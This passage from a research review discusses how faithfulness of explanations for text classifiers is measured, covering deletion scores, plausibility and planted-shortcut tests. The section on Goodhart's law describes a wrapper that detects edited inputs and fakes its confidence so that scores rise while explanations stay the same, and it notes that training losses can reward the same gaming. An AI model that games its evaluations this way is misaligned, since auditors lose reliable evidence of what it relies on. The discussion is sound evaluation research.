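The constraint produced better deletion scores than supervision on the silver rationales, with a sufficiency of 0.040 against 0.053 and a comprehensiveness of 0.204 against 0.191. A baseline that only controlled the number of paragraphs scored 0.063 and 0.181. The differences are small, and Chalkidis and colleagues give no error bars. The constraint also rewards something close to what the scores measure, since both compare the model's probabilities under different selections of text. The constraint uses no rationale labels, but the researchers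 used the silver rationales to choose its form and the share of paragraphs.

On 50 cases annotated by a legal expert, agreement with the expert was also slightly higher with the constraint (53.6 against 51.4 per cent on a ranking score), but the difference was well within one standard deviation. Random selection scored 35.1 per cent.

A model that can use only the selected paragraphs should be faithful by design. In this model, though, two transformer layers mix information between the paragraphs before the selection, so a selected paragraph can carry facts from a discarded one. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happens.

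### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show most clearly, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, that these scores can rise without explanations becoming more faithful. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The researchers put a wrapper around a trained classifier, containing a second model that recognises whether a text is complete, consists only of highlighted words, or has had its highlighted words removed. For complete texts, the wrapper passes on the classifier's normal output. It reports full confidence in the predicted class when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when they are removed.

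On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations for complete reviews. It raised the score of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper.

Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper deliberately, and nobody has shown that IvRA, UNIREX or REFER contains anything so explicit. But the deletion losses reward the same behaviour. A model can lower the comprehensiveness loss by highlighting the words it uses, by coming to use the words it highlights, or by becoming less confident when it detects that words have been deleted. Only the first two make the explanation accurate. UNIREX's random control suggests that the third contributes. A simple check for IvRA would be to score random highlights on a model before and after training it for comprehensiveness.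 If their score rose too, part of IvRA's improvement would come from the model's reaction to deletion. A second check would be to test IvRA's highlights on the model as it was before this training.

The problem can arise without deliberate manipulation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score validated on one set of systems may no longer be valid once researchers build new systems to raise it. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer on explanations chosen with ten faithfulness measures. Using more scores may help, but only if they have different weaknesses. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses faithfulness scores to check the explanations it trains language models on, and acknowledges that nobody has access to the truly faithful ones.

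### Objections to deleting words

Deletion scores have weaknesses even for models that never trained on them. A review with words deleted is unlike ordinary training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the strangeness of the text as well as the loss of evidence. Replacing the words with a marker has a similar weakness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) replaces important words with a note that they have been redacted, which works only if the model interprets the note as marking removed words.

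One remedy is to delete the words from the training data too and train a new model. Gaps are then normal input, but the explanation describes the original model, not the new one. Another remedy is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, so that missing words are familiar input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at scale with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct masked words. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

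Training a model on randomly masked texts makes the deletion test fairer if the model isn't also trained to raise its score. A deletion loss would still reward lower confidence on masked texts. Masking the words an explanation highlights also tends to remove the most telling ones, which random masking rarely does.

A second objection is that the evidence can be redundant. When a review contains plenty of evidence, a model may rely on other words once the highlighted ones are removed, so an accurate highlight gets a low comprehensiveness score. Some attention heads can also compensate for what others lose. A loss that rewards a large drop in confidence would then penalise a correct explanation, or teach the model to stop using the spare evidence. Ignoring that evidence could make the model more fragile, and may be one reason IvRA lost more accuracy when trained for comprehensiveness than when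 trained for sufficiency.

The third objection is that there is nothing to check the scores against. Researchers delete words to find out which ones matter, then delete words again to confirm the answer. The scores are still used, for instance in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how removing attention layers affects a model's explanations.

### Plausibility as the alternative

Mihaila's *Learning to Explain* (January 2026) uses these three objections to argue for judging explanations by plausibility instead. Mihaila considers agreement with human rationales "a more principled evaluation framework" where the stakes are high and people have to interpret the output. The paper's method leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small separate network, ExpNet, which uses BERT's last-layer attention to and from the classification token to predict which words people would mark.

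ExpNet learned from two tasks at a time and was tested on a third. On each task, it had the highest F1 score of all the methods for matching human rationales. It scored 0.473 on hate speech, compared with 0.396 for the best of 12 established methods. On grammatical errors it scored 0.468, while all 12 established methods scored lower than random marking, which scored 0.387.

These results show that attention contains information about which words people consider important, but they don't show which words BERT used. Mihaila trained and evaluated ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly, where human reasons and the model's reasons are most likely to coincide. In the limitations section, Mihaila writes that the outputs reflect "annotator reasoning patterns" and are not ground truth. Plausibility is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, since ExpNet is trained on human-like rationales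 and scored on agreement with human rationales.

Faithfulness is most worth aiming for when a model may be using information it shouldn't. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini give the example of checking whether a model relies on a protected attribute such as gender or religion. Suppose a hate-speech classifier flags a post because it contains the word "Muslim". An explainer trained on human rationales will tend to highlight an insult elsewhere in the post, since that is what annotators mark. Its explanation would look reasonable but hide the bias. An auditor needs to know whether an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility only measures whether people find it convincing.

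Faults in the measurements are a reason to improve them, and don't make the question less important. Hsia and colleagues draw a comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that researchers settled on after years of weaker proposals.

### Planting a feature with a known effect

To test attribution methods against a known answer, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial shortcuts to text datasets. They therefore knew which words the trained models should depend on, and checked whether the methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular methods did poorly on BERT and LSTM classifiers even when the shortcut was simple, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT.

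*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also plants a shortcut in film reviews and compares several attribution methods. It then looks at reviews without the planted shortcut. In one that ended "Rating: 4/10", a method called HTA gave the token "10" a score of 0.869. The rating looks like a shortcut that was already in the data. A person marking reasons for a negative verdict might well choose "talentless" from the same review instead.

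The main experiments on IvRA, UNIREX and REFER include no test of this kind. To run one, a researcher could insert into the training reviews a meaningless word that gives away the label, train a model with the deletion losses, and see whether its explanations highlight the word. Because the losses can change what the model relies on, the researcher would also have to confirm that the trained model still uses the word, for example by inserting it into reviews with the opposite label and counting how many predictions flip. This check deletes nothing, and the edited reviews resemble those in training. A method that highlights the inserted word might still miss evidence spread over a whole paragraph, but a method that misses the word fails an easy test, even if its comprehensiveness score is high.
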